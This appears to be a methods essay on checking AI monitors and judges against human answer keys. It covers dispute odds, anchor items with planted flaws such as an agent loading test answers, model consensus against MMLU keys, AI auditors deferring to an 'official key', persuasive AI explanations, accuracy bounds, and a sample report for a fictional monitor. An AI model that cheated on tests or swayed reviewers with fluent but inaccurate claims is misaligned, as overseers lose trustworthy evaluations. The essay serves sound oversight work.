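Let *a* be the assessor's true accuracy and *h* the true accuracy of the labelers' answers in the key. When the two sides disagree on a yes/no item, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the odds in favor of the assessor are

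*a*(1 − *h*) to *h*(1 − *a*)

If the assessor is 95% accurate and the labelers are 85% accurate, the odds that the assessor is right on a disputed item are 0.1425 to 0.0425, so it is right on 77% of disputed items. If the assessor is 80% accurate and the labelers are 90% accurate, the odds are 0.08 to 0.18, so it is right on only 31%.

Shared errors move these figures further from 50%, because an item that both sides get wrong never becomes a dispute. With independent errors, the 95% assessor and the 85% labelers would both be wrong on 0.75% of items. If they are instead both wrong on 3%, the labelers are wrong alone on 12% of items and the assessor on 2%, so the assessor is right on 86% of disputes.

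When the behavior is rare, it also matters which side flagged the transcript. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain the behavior. The assessor catches 95% of them, the labelers catch 80%, and each side wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| Who flagged the transcript | Truly bad | Truly clean | Assessor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the assessor | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| Only the labelers | 4 | 98 | 96% |

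The assessor is right in 53% of these disputes overall, but its rate in each row is quite different from that average. Most flags raised by only one side are false alarms, even when that side is the better judge.

The formula requires the assessor's true accuracy, which is what the evaluator is trying to measure. The evaluator can't derive it from a single agreement rate, as shown in the section on latent-class models. Swapping the two accuracies in the first example leaves the agreement rate unchanged, but makes the assessor right on 23% of disputes instead of 77%.

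### Anchor items and planted flaws

Anchor items let the evaluator judge disagreements without relying on either side, because their answers are already known. The evaluator mixes them in with ordinary items, has both the assessor and the labelers judge them, and counts who was right when they disagreed. This count doesn't assume that the two sides' errors are independent. With 200 anchor items, an assessor that is 95% accurate and labelers who are 85% accurate should disagree on about 37. If the assessor is right on 28 of those, it is right in an estimated 76% of disagreements, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 87%.

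The usual way to make an anchor item is to plant a flaw, for example by taking a transcript and inserting a script that loads the test answers. The original transcript may contain a flaw that nobody noticed, so it doesn't automatically count as a clean anchor item. It is better to identify clean items with a check that doesn't depend on reading the transcript, such as using a log to confirm that the agent never opened the forbidden file.

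Planted flaws can mislead in other ways:

- Disputes tend to arise on hard items, so obvious flaws reveal little about them. The evaluator should hide flaws at several levels of difficulty and report the results for each.
- An assessor may notice the editing instead of the flaw, for instance because the inserted lines are in a different style. Making harmless edits to the clean items guards against this.
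- Flaws might make up half of the anchor items but only 1% of real transcripts. In that case the evaluator should use the anchor items to estimate each side's sensitivity and specificity, then recalculate the table above with the real prevalence.

Published figures for how often the assessor is right in a dispute vary too much to apply to other disputes. In the *AI Security Leaderboard* review, the assessor was right on 21% of disputes. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) examined 100 disputes between a model that answers questions about images and the dataset's labels. The model was wrong in 45, the label was wrong in 37, and 18 were ambiguous. For *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), the author labeled 30 parts of answers without seeing an AI judge's verdicts, then reviewed the 12 disagreements. Five were the author's errors, three were the judge's, and four were borderline.

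The evaluator then multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence, which is how many times more often that evidence would turn up if the assessor were right than if the labelers were. For example, if the assessor starts with a 77% chance of being right and an independent reviewer is right on 90% of items, a verdict for the assessor multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and raises that chance to 97%. A verdict for the labelers divides the odds by 9 and lowers the chance to 27%. A reviewer who shares the assessor's errors should move the odds much less.

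### When many models agree against the key

Agreement among models is the easiest evidence to collect. In a preprint dated December 1, 2026, Yue and Vance gave 5,406 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Yue and Vance could resolve 63 of these, and the key was wrong on all of them.

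One question was about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

When a question has more than two options, the models can be wrong even if the key is wrong too. Their shared answer was right on 61 of the 63 questions. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option on the other.

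This is strong evidence that unanimous objections are reliable, though not quite as strong as 63 out of 63 suggests. Experts had already corrected 34 of these keys in MMLU-Redux, a review described in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). Those corrections didn't depend on the 12 models, but they have been public since 2024, so some of the models may have seen them in training. Yue and Vance identified the other 29 errors themselves. If the key was right on all six unresolved questions, the objections were justified 91% of the time.

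Requiring all 12 models to object also missed most of the known errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected the keys to 85 of the 5,406 questions, and the models unanimously objected to only 34 of those 85 original keys, leaving 51 (60%) undetected. As with Guo's image classifiers, a single model that repeats the key's mistake prevents a unanimous objection, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the key is correct.

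Models can also agree because they learned the same mistake. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, asked five models 59 questions about serious errors that the European Union had corrected in its published laws. The models had no access to the documents. Of the answers that committed to one version, 45% gave the erroneous one. All five models gave the corrected version on six questions and the erroneous version on three. One of those three was about plastics that touch food. The law as first published made a test optional and the correction made it mandatory, but every model answered that it was optional.

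If these models had been checking a key with the corrected text, they would have unanimously objected on those three questions and been wrong each time. These questions aren't typical, because Gracia chose passages whose first official version was wrong. The models also differed from the ones Yue and Vance tested, and one had only 7 billion parameters. Still, the two results are compatible, because a model can work out the GDP question from definitions but can't work out by reasoning that an official text was later amended. Agreement among models deserves more weight when the answer can be derived than when it has to be remembered.

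Gracia did not show that the errors came from training data, but training data contains many errors that a model could learn. For 95.5% of the 2,082 corrections that Gracia could test in one legal training dataset, the dataset lacked the correction and still had the erroneous text.

In two smaller studies, model agreement was a reason to review a label but not to change it. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found 134 questions about images on which every model that gave a readable answer disagreed with the key, and treated them only as candidates for review. When two of its models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% by chance. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), a hand check of three questions on which models disagreed with the label found independent evidence that the label was wrong in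 only one case.

Repeated answers from the same model are even weaker evidence. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter model each medical exam question eight times. On the main benchmark, 746 questions got eight identical answers, and 100 of those answers were wrong. On a benchmark of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a similar limit for an AI verifier that flagged errors in answers about heart disease. Items that the verifier flagged in only one of the experiment's four arms were real errors 26% of the time. This rose to 56% for items flagged in all four, but a third of those flags were still the verifier's own mistakes.

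The earlier measurements of correlated AI judges suggest that a dozen models may be worth only about two independent votes. If each model is right 90% of the time, two such votes would multiply the odds that their shared answer is correct by 81, which is often enough to settle a dispute in their favor. Twelve independent votes would multiply those odds by about 280 billion, which is more confidence than any real panel of models justifies.

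### AI auditors

An evaluator can also ask one strong model to examine the key instead of counting votes. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) did this for medical exam questions after testing twelve models on 3,076 of them. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed the keys of 612 questions in shuffled order. It saw each question, its options and the key, but no model's answer, and it chose its own answer before rating the key. A second AI reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every key the auditor flagged. A flag counted only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

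| Questions | Audited | Flagged at first | Flags that stood | Of these, key wrong or outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 68 | 65 | 19 |
| Four leading models disagreed | 445 | 68 | 60 | 6 |
| All twelve models answered correctly | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The auditor judged the key wrong or outdated in only 25 of the 125 upheld flags. In the other 100, it found the question ambiguous or flawed, or another option equally defensible. Replacing the key with the models' answer on all 125 would therefore mostly swap one defensible answer for another. The ambiguity also weakens the case for trusting a majority of models. On 94 of the questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight chose the same answer, but the second reviewer's own answer matched theirs on only 45.

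The assessor flagged none of the 60 control questions, but this is limited evidence of a low false alarm rate. Twelve models had already agreed with the key on these questions, so a thirteenth would probably agree too. Even without that problem, zero flags in 60 are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 5%. A better test would include hard questions whose keys are known to be right and questions whose keys the evaluator had deliberately changed. No clinician checked the flags, which Nananukul and Kejriwal released for clinicians to review.

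Showing the key to the auditor creates another problem. In *GradeTrap*, Dessai (2026) tested whether three models would change their answers when an image attributed a different answer to an authority. Each image contained a question, a student's answer that matched the model's usual one, and a card with a conflicting answer. Only the card's heading varied. Dessai instructed the models to solve the question independently and ignore any answer, review or official key in the image.

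| Heading on the card | Share of responses giving the conflicting answer |
|---|---|
| Alternative answer | 5.4% |
| Peer review | 7.2% |
| Teacher review | 12.3% |
| Official answer key | 24.9% |

Calling the same answer the official key raised its share by 19.5 percentage points (95% interval 13.6 to 25.7). The share rose from 4% to 31% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 8% to 35% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 4% to 9% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

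Dessai's questions were trade-offs with two defensible answers, so the experiment measured how often the models switched, not how often they were wrong. Models may defer less when one answer is plainly right, and the three tested were all small, fast models. If the medical auditor also tended to defer, it would have accepted some faulty keys, so its 125 flags would be an undercount. An evaluator can avoid the problem by having the auditor answer before it sees the key, then showing it both answers without saying which is official.

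### When an explanation persuades without informing

An AI assessor can usually explain its verdict, which may help a reviewer find the decisive line of a transcript in seconds. But the reviewer may also change their mind because the explanation is long, fluent and full of details they never check, and the correction to the key would look the same in both cases.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change participants' views on British policy issues in text conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of factual claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims explained 75%. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate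 ones, with a correlation of 0.05 between the share of claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied.

The advantage depended on how much the AI said. When the researchers limited it to a human debater's message length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than coached human debaters. This suggests limiting the length of any case the assessor makes to a reviewer. But a limit would weaken good arguments as well as bad ones, and the study did not test whether it leads to more accurate verdicts. The participants were also members of the public discussing policy, not specialists with the evidence in front of them.

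In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to a reviewer's job. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on surgery, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. Participants recorded their confidence in each option, read GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew the model was usually but not always right. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants were right on 74% after their research, so on average they would have done slightly better by accepting its answer.

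The research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as confirmation. Half of the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. Those participants were right 73% of the time. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

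GPT-4 is an old model, and the participants lacked the expertise of a good reviewer. But expertise doesn't fully protect people from wrong AI suggestions. Wang and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which such suggestions lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, although the physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the AI.

### Evidence, fresh verdicts and opposing arguments

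The best reason to side with the assessor is evidence that a reviewer can check without trusting whoever supplied it. If the assessor reports that line 212 loads the test answers, the reviewer can open line 212. It is easier to show this way that a flaw exists than that it doesn't, so whichever side claims a flaw should have to point to it. This includes the labelers when the assessor passed the item.

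Gracia found that when the five models saw the erroneous and corrected passages side by side, they chose the corrected one only 53% of the time, and naming the law made no difference. When each passage was dated and labeled as the original or the official correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. Human reviewers need the same information, since someone who checks the original law will find the same error as the model and wrongly confirm it.

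If no such evidence settles the matter, a reviewer can judge the item afresh without seeing either answer. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* tried this with a committee of AI judges, each of which answered the question from the image alone. The paper's results for the 100 disputes imply these counts:

| | Label wrong | Label right | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee upheld the label | 1 | 30 | 4 |
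| Committee rejected the label or reached no majority | 36 | 15 | 14 |

Excluding ambiguous cases, the label was right in 30 of the 31 cases where the committee upheld it and wrong in 36 of the 51 where it didn't. A decision to uphold the label therefore multiplies the odds that it is right by about 25, while a failure to uphold it multiplies the odds that it is wrong by only about 3. The committee may have made some of the same mistakes as the model that raised the disputes, which would explain why its objections are weaker evidence than its support.

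Hiding the source of each answer from a judge doesn't remove errors the judge shares with the assessor. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which presents an index of how exposed jobs are to AI, asked three AI judges and four people to choose between the index's labels and a benchmark's. The judges saw the two labels in random order, without their sources. The paper still doesn't count the results as evidence, partly because the AI judges used the same scoring guide as the models that had produced the index. Agreement might have shown only how models of 2026 tend to answer under that guide. For a fair test, the paper recommends using people with experience of the jobs.

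There is little experimental evidence that hearing both sides protects a reviewer from a one-sided case, though it should. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people answered difficult questions with the help of an older model, GPT-3.5. They answered 69% correctly, or 73% if they had also read one AI-written argument for each option. The model alone answered 75% correctly. Debates in which each side can answer the other might help more, but the experiment did not test them.

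Arguments seem to work better when they include new facts. When answers were unanimous, Wang and colleagues had the model search for documents that supported other options and then answer again. This overturned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without documents overturned none of the 746 answers on the main benchmark. Even with documents, an answer that survives the challenge is only slightly more likely to be right. If 13.4% of answers are wrong at first, and the documents overturn 14% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones, 12% of the surviving answers are still wrong.

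UK AISI has outlined a form of debate that allows for human error. One AI system defends a claim, another attacks it, and a person answers the questions on which the argument rests. The attacker may overrule the person on a small fixed share of questions, so in theory the defender can win only with an argument that would hold even if that share of human answers were wrong. This share is hard to choose because debaters might steer toward unusual questions that people often get wrong, and because human error is hard to measure where nobody has the right answers. The idea is still useful in a single dispute, where a reviewer can ask whether the verdict would stand if the human judgment it most depends on were wrong.

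### A procedure for one disputed item

1. **Rule out a slip.** Confirm that the key contains the answer the labelers actually gave, and that both sides judged the same question under the same instructions. Some MMLU errors are this simple. For example, *Are We Done with MMLU?* describes questions for which the original source gives B as the answer but the dataset has C.

2. **Write down the starting odds.** Take them from the anchor items, using the figures for this direction of dispute. Decide now how sure you need to be before changing or confirming an answer, for example 95%.

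3. **Look for evidence that settles the question.** Ask for the exact location of the alleged flaw. Rerun the code, open the file or look up the version of the rule that was in force. If this settles the matter, record the evidence and stop. A script that demonstrably loaded the test answers outweighs any starting odds.

4. **Get a fresh verdict.** Choose a qualified person who has seen neither answer nor any explanation, and adjust the odds according to how well that person does on anchor items. Suppose only the assessor flagged a transcript, so the starting probability from the first table is 16%. If an independent reviewer with the labelers' error rates also flags it, the probability rises to 94%. If the reviewer passes it, the probability falls to 4%, but only if the reviewer isn't likely to miss the flaw for the same reason as the labelers.

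5. **Compare the two cases.** If the item is still in doubt, show the reviewer both answers in random order and without their sources. Give each answer a short case of the same length, with a reference for every factual claim. The reviewer may change the verdict from step 4 only by naming a fact that they have checked.

6. **Limit the weight of model agreement.** Count any number of similar models as one or two votes, and as less if they could all have learned the answer from the same faulty text.

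7. **Leave the item unresolved if the odds don't reach the level set in step 2.** Do the same if the necessary evidence is missing, or if qualified reviewers have checked the same evidence and still disagree about a fact. If both answers are defensible, classify the item as ambiguous instead. An unresolved item shouldn't keep its original label by default, because that would count every doubtful case against the assessor. Mark it as unresolved and calculate the score both ways.

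## Showing that the assessor beats the labelers, and reporting the result

After auditing the key and resolving the disputes that the evidence can settle, an evaluator may want to claim that the assessor agrees with people as well as people agree with each other, that it is more accurate than the average labeler, or that it is accurate enough for a particular use. Each claim needs its own evidence, but researchers sometimes treat good agreement with people as proof of accuracy.

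### Agreement as good as between people

When experts disagree about the truth, an evaluator can check whether the assessor disagrees with them more or less than they disagree with each other. Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Discrepancy Ratio*, turned this comparison into a measure, applied it to two medical imaging tasks, and concluded that their models did better than even the best human experts. *Learn2Agree* (2021) uses a similar ratio based on Cohen's kappa, and takes a value above 1 to mean that the model performs better than the average annotator.

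A ratio like this can't establish that by itself. Suppose three labelers each get 80% of yes/no items right and make independent errors, so any two of them agree on 68%.

| Compared with one of the labelers | True accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 80% | 68% |
| Perfect assessor | 100% | 80% |
| Assessor that always predicts the majority vote | 89.6% | 84% |
| Assessor that repeats half of each labeler's errors | 75% | 75% |

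The assessor in the last row is less accurate than any of the labelers, but it agrees with them more often than they agree with each other. The assessor that predicts the majority vote agrees with the labelers more often than a perfect assessor does. A good assessor can also fail this comparison. In the earlier example, two labelers who shared errors agreed with each other on 95% of items, but with a more accurate assessor on only 77%.

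In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) used this kind of comparison to validate two AI judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The judges rated other models' reasoning and final answers on 20 safety principles, from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical risk). Three people rated 80 of the same texts, which gave 1,600 ratings per person.

| Text and measure | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|
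| Reasoning, kappa for "unsafe" | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Reasoning, identical rating | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Final answer, kappa for "unsafe" | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Final answer, identical rating | 84.3% | 86.7% |

They conclude that the judges are a reliable proxy for human safety judgments. This is reasonable if the goal is to reproduce people's ratings, although 80 texts is a small sample for such small differences. But the judges could get these results either by being more accurate than the three people or by having learned the errors people tend to share.

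### A cap for the labelers and a floor for the assessor

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) shows how to support the stronger claim without knowing any right answers. The method puts an upper bound on the average labeler's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound is higher, the model is more accurate than the average labeler, provided two assumptions hold.

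The cap on the labelers comes from the fact that two labelers always agree when both are right. Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be their accuracies. If one labeler being right makes the other no less likely to be right, then both are right on at least *h*₁*h*₂ of the items, so

agreement ≥ share on which both are right ≥ *h*₁*h*₂

Averaging over all pairs turns the right-hand side into the square of the average accuracy. Taking the square root gives

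average labeler's accuracy ≤ √(mean agreement between labelers)

If the labelers agree on 72% of items, the cap is √0.72, or 84.9%.

The averaging step is exact only if it includes each labeler's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%. Including it raises the cap to 90.2% with three labelers and 88.1% with five. Xu and colleagues report both caps and use the simpler one, which leaves out self-agreement, for their confidence scores. The simpler cap is safe when the labelers are equally accurate and only slightly too low when they aren't. If three labelers' accuracies were spread as widely as 70%, 80% and 95%, the true cap would be 85.2% instead of 84.9%.

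The floor for the assessor is its ordinary measured score against the combined key. The measured score and the true accuracy differ only in their second terms:

measured score = both right + same wrong answer

true accuracy = both right + assessor right where the key is wrong

The measured score is therefore no higher than the true accuracy if, on the items where the key is wrong, the assessor gives the right answer at least as often as it repeats the key's wrong one. With yes/no items, this means repeating no more than half of the key's errors. An assessor that meets this condition and matches the key on 90% of items is at least 90% accurate, which is above the 84.9% cap. With only three labelers, the cap is 90.2%, so a score of 90% would fall just short.

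Using the combined key matters because agreement with an individual labeler usually gives a floor too low to be useful. In the example with three 80% labelers, the cap is 82.5%. A perfect assessor agrees with each labeler on only 80% of items, which is below the cap, but it agrees with their majority vote on 89.6% and passes. The published ratings from *Chain of Risk* have the same limitation. For identical ratings, the caps are 89.9% for reasoning and 91.8% for final answers, both above the judges' agreement with individual people. These figures therefore don't show that the judges beat the people, though agreement with a combined human rating might.

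Chance also affects both limits, so Xu and colleagues subtract a margin based on Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about how the results are distributed. By their formula, an evaluator with 72% agreement and a 90% score would need about 1,700 items for 95% confidence with the simple cap, and about 12,000 with the stricter cap for five labelers.

They applied the method to SNLI, a language-inference dataset with 10,000 test items and five labelers for each. The simple cap was 87.9% and the strict one 90.4%. SemBERT, a 2020 model, scored 91.9%. By their calculation, this gave more than 99.9% confidence that it was better than the average labeler. But SemBERT was trained on human labels from the same dataset, so it could have learned the labelers' mistakes, and the confidence figure doesn't account for that.

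### Checking the assumptions

Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on images of 20 to 40 colored shapes. Ten online workers named the most common color in each of 100 images and the most common shape in another 100, and a program recorded the right answers. Workers were right 83.6% of the time on color and 54.2% on shape. When another worker was right about the same image, those rates rose to 85.0% and 58.6%, so the assumption behind the cap held.

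This assumption can fail when labelers have different specialties. Suppose half the items are about code and half about company policy. One labeler is always right about code and right 60% of the time about policy, and the other is the reverse. Both are 80% accurate, but they agree on only 60% of items, so the cap is 77.5%. An assessor that is 79% accurate could pass the test and still be worse than both labelers.

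The assumption behind the floor also held in the image experiment. When the workers' combined answer about shape was wrong, a weaker model gave the right answer 58% of the time and a stronger one 89%. These percentages match 11 and 17 out of 19 images, so the test was small. It was also easy, because the models were shape detectors trained on computer-generated images and probably never saw a human label. Xu and colleagues call the assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it, but an assessor trained on human judgments may have learned to make the labelers' mistakes.

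To see what can go wrong, suppose a third of yes/no items are misleading. Five labelers each have a 40% chance of answering a misleading item correctly and a 90% chance on any other item, and their errors are otherwise independent. The answer key is their majority vote.

| | |
|---|---|
| Agreement between two labelers | 72% |
| Cap on the average labeler's accuracy | 84.9% |
| Average labeler's true accuracy | 73.3% |
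| True accuracy of the key | 76.7% |
| Assessor's agreement with the key | 90% |
| Assessor's true accuracy if it repeats nine-tenths of the key's errors | 71.3% |

The assessor passes by 5 points but is less accurate than the average labeler. The cap on the labelers' accuracy was correct, since their accuracy is below 84.9%, but the floor on the assessor's accuracy was wrong. Any assessor that scored 90% here would break the second assumption, because the key is right on only 76.7% of items, so on at least 13.3% of items the assessor must match the key by making the same error.

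An evaluator can test this assumption with a sample of items where the key is known to be wrong. If these are yes/no items, the assessor should get clearly more than half of them right. An assessor with no real advantage would get 15 or more of 20 right only about 2% of the time. The errors must come from a random recheck or from anchor items that the labelers got wrong. Errors found by rechecking the disputes don't count, because the assessor was right on all of them by definition.

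An evaluator who can recheck items can compare the assessor with the key more directly. On yes/no items, a perfect recheck of every dispute gives the exact difference in accuracy between the two, whatever errors they share, as explained in the audit section. The bounds are more useful as a first check before an audit, or for questions that nobody can reliably recheck.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

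On some questions nobody can supply the right answer, but specialists can still reject wrong ones. A cardiologist may be sure that an illness isn't a heart condition without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate accuracy from such judgments. For each multiple-choice question, the evaluator picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that option's field whether it is right. The specialist's reply either identifies the right answer or rules out one option.

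If the assessor has the right answer, it never chooses the ruled-out option. If it is wrong, it chooses that option with probability 1/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of options, because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. Let *x* be the share of "no" items on which the assessor chooses the ruled-out option. Then

accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1)*x*

With four options, an assessor that chooses the ruled-out one on 5% of items is 85% accurate.

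A ruled-out option carries less information than a full answer. For questions with *K* options and an assessor with accuracy *A*, the evaluator needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many ruled-out options as ordinary labels to get the same precision. That is about 3.4 times as many for four options and 85% accuracy, and 71 times for 16 options and 20% accuracy.

Yin and colleagues tested the method by simulating the specialists from known answers. On medical exam questions, 300 ruled-out options gave an average estimate of 92.7% for GPT-5 nano, the same as the full key. On a small set of Japanese company reports with 16 possible industries, the estimate was 11%, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, compared with 19% from ordinary labels. They recommend combining the estimates from both kinds of label and giving more weight to the more precise one.

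Yin and colleagues simulated specialists who never made mistakes, but real ones do, and the formula multiplies the effect of their errors. If 1% of the "no" answers wrongly reject the right option, a perfect assessor's estimated accuracy falls to 97% with four options and to 85% with 16. The method also requires questions with a fixed list of options, exactly one of which is right. That excludes many safety judgments, but they suggest that finding the cause of a software fault could fit, because the engineers responsible for each component can often say that the fault isn't in theirs. The method measures only the assessor's accuracy, so showing that the assessor beats people requires a separate estimate of people's accuracy.

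### Accurate enough for the job

An assessor can beat every labeler and still not be good enough for its intended use. If people catch 60% of sabotage and the assessor catches 70%, a developer who relies on the assessor alone will miss 30%. An assessor that does worse than people may still be good enough to choose which transcripts they read first.

The pass mark should therefore depend on the intended use. The earlier assessor that caught 95 of the 100 bad transcripts among 10,000 also raised 99 false alarms. If those 10,000 transcripts are one day's monitoring, the evaluator has to decide whether 5 misses a day are tolerable and whether anyone has time to check the 194 flagged transcripts.

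An assessor's verdicts can be correct but miss other problems that matter. Li, Hou and colleagues tried several ways of steering a model away from unsafe output, and one setting scored especially well on an AI judge's safety ratings. When they read the outputs, they found repetitive or off-topic text. They suggest that the judge may have rated this text safe because it contained nothing harmful. The judge may well have been right about safety, but choosing a setting on its ratings alone would have been a mistake.

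### Carrying doubt about the key into the interval

A corrected score also needs an interval that reflects uncertainty about the key. In the earlier example, the key accepts 95% of right verdicts and 30% of wrong ones, and the correction turns a measured score of 82% into a true accuracy of 80%. The evaluator has to estimate both rates from adjudicated items, and the correction divides any error in those estimates by the difference between the rates, 0.65.

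*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives an approximate formula for the resulting uncertainty. Let *r* be the measured score, *θ* the true accuracy, *s* and *α* the key's rates of agreement with right and wrong verdicts, *N* the number of items scored, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ the numbers of adjudicated items on which the assessor was right and wrong. Then

variance ≈ [*r*(1 − *r*)/*N* + *θ*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *θ*)²*α*(1 − *α*)/*m*₀] / (*s* − *α*)²

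Here are the results for the example, with 200 adjudicated items:

| Method | 95% interval around 80% |
|---|---|
| 2,000 scored items, agreement rates known exactly | ± 2.6 points |
| 2,000 scored items, rates estimated from the 200 | ± 6.6 points |
| 20,000 scored items, rates estimated from the 200 | ± 6.1 points |
| The 200 adjudicated items alone | ± 5.5 points |

Scoring ten times as many items barely narrows the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 items. The evaluator would do better to ignore the correction and report the assessor's accuracy on those 200. The paper found a similar result when using AI judges to measure other models' accuracy. Correcting the judge's verdicts took fewer human labels than auditing the answers directly in only 6 of 56 pairings on one exam benchmark, and in none of 56 on another.

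The adjudicators can be wrong too. If nobody knows how reliable they are, one label per item isn't enough to determine a single value for the accuracy, so the evaluator can only report a range.

Doubt about the key also affects pass or fail decisions. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, using an AI judge whose error rates are estimated from human labels. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the judge appears to catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 10% of good answers. A model exactly at the limit would then have 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75% = 30% of its answers flagged. With 10,000 verdicts and the judge's error rates known exactly, a model could pass with up to 29.2% of its answers flagged. If the error rates are instead estimated from 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, that maximum drops to 25.0%, so a model needs an estimated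 failure rate of about 19% or lower to pass the 25% limit.

The same method can test whether an assessor meets its own pass mark, with wrong verdicts in place of failures and the answer key in place of the judge. Feng and colleagues assume that the human labels are right, but say this may not hold for safety judgments because people disagree about them. They also warn that choosing the judge on the same data used to calibrate it would make false passes more likely.

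An evaluator can narrow the interval by assuming that the error rates fall within limits. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, set these limits from the human-labeled items, using the range that contains the judge's error rate with 75% probability. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped the items by the judge's confidence. However, the result is biased when the true rate is outside the limits, which is fairly likely with a 75% range. The lower error may be worth the bias when tracking an average over time, but for a pass or fail decision the evaluator should also report the result with wider limits.

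### A one-page report

The report should describe what happened to the unresolved items, even if the score leaves them out. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) calculates how often human and AI verdicts differ, but only over tasks where the human gave a verdict. It excludes tasks that the human marked "NA", both because the AI judges didn't have that option and because such tasks are often hard even for people. This rule is sensible, but if the judges do worse on hard tasks, the reported disagreement rate will be too low.

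The following report is for a fictional assessor called Lantern.

| | |
|---|---|
| **Question** | Did the agent read the test answers? |
| **Use** | Choosing which benchmark runs people check before publication |
| **Items** | 1,000 runs drawn at random from those with unusually high scores |
| **Key** | Majority vote of three labelers, who agreed with each other 80% of the time |
| **Pass mark** | Fixed before Lantern saw any item: the lower end of the 95% interval for true accuracy must be at least 92%, with unresolved items counted as errors |
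| **Raw score** | 900 of 1,000 (90.0%) |
| **Recheck** | All 100 disputes and a random 300 of the 900 agreed items |
| **Disputes** | Lantern right on 62, key right on 30, unresolved 8 |
| **Agreed items** | Both wrong on 6 of 300, so an estimated 18 of 900 |
| **Corrected score** | 94.4% (95% interval 92.3% to 95.5%), or 95.2% if Lantern was right on all the unresolved items |
| **Unresolved** | 8 disputes with missing file logs |
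| **Compared with people** | 3.2 points more accurate than the key, or 2.4 to 4.0 depending on the unresolved items |
| **Who changed the key** | Three engineers who had neither labeled the items nor worked on Lantern, and who saw no earlier answers. They changed 68 labels and cited a transcript line or file log for 57 of them. The original key remains on file. |
| **Result** | Pass |

The interval covers only these 1,000 runs and assumes that the panel's verdicts are right. The report should also show how the score depends on the number of shared errors. These figures count the unresolved items as errors:

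| Shared errors among the 900 agreed items | Lantern's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, as if only the disputes needed checking | 96.2% |
| 7, the lower end of the 95% interval | 95.5% |
| 18, the best estimate | 94.4% |
| 39, the upper end of the interval | 92.3% |
| 78, the upper end if the panel missed half of them | 88.4% |

Lantern would have failed with 90.0% against the original key and passed easily with 96.2% after a recheck of the disputes alone. The raw score of 90.0% is also above the cap on the average labeler's accuracy, √0.80 or 89.4%, but the margin is too small to mean much with 1,000 items. The recheck is better evidence that Lantern beats the labelers' majority vote.

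Lantern passes only narrowly. It stays above 92% only if it shares at most 42 errors with the labelers, so at the upper end of the interval the panel must have caught at least 93% of the shared errors. Suppose the panel also judged 60 anchor items with planted flaws and found 57. That is a detection rate of 95%, but its 95% interval runs from 86% to 99%, and planted flaws may be easier to find than errors that both the labelers and Lantern made. The evaluator should test the panel on more and harder anchor items before relying on the pass.
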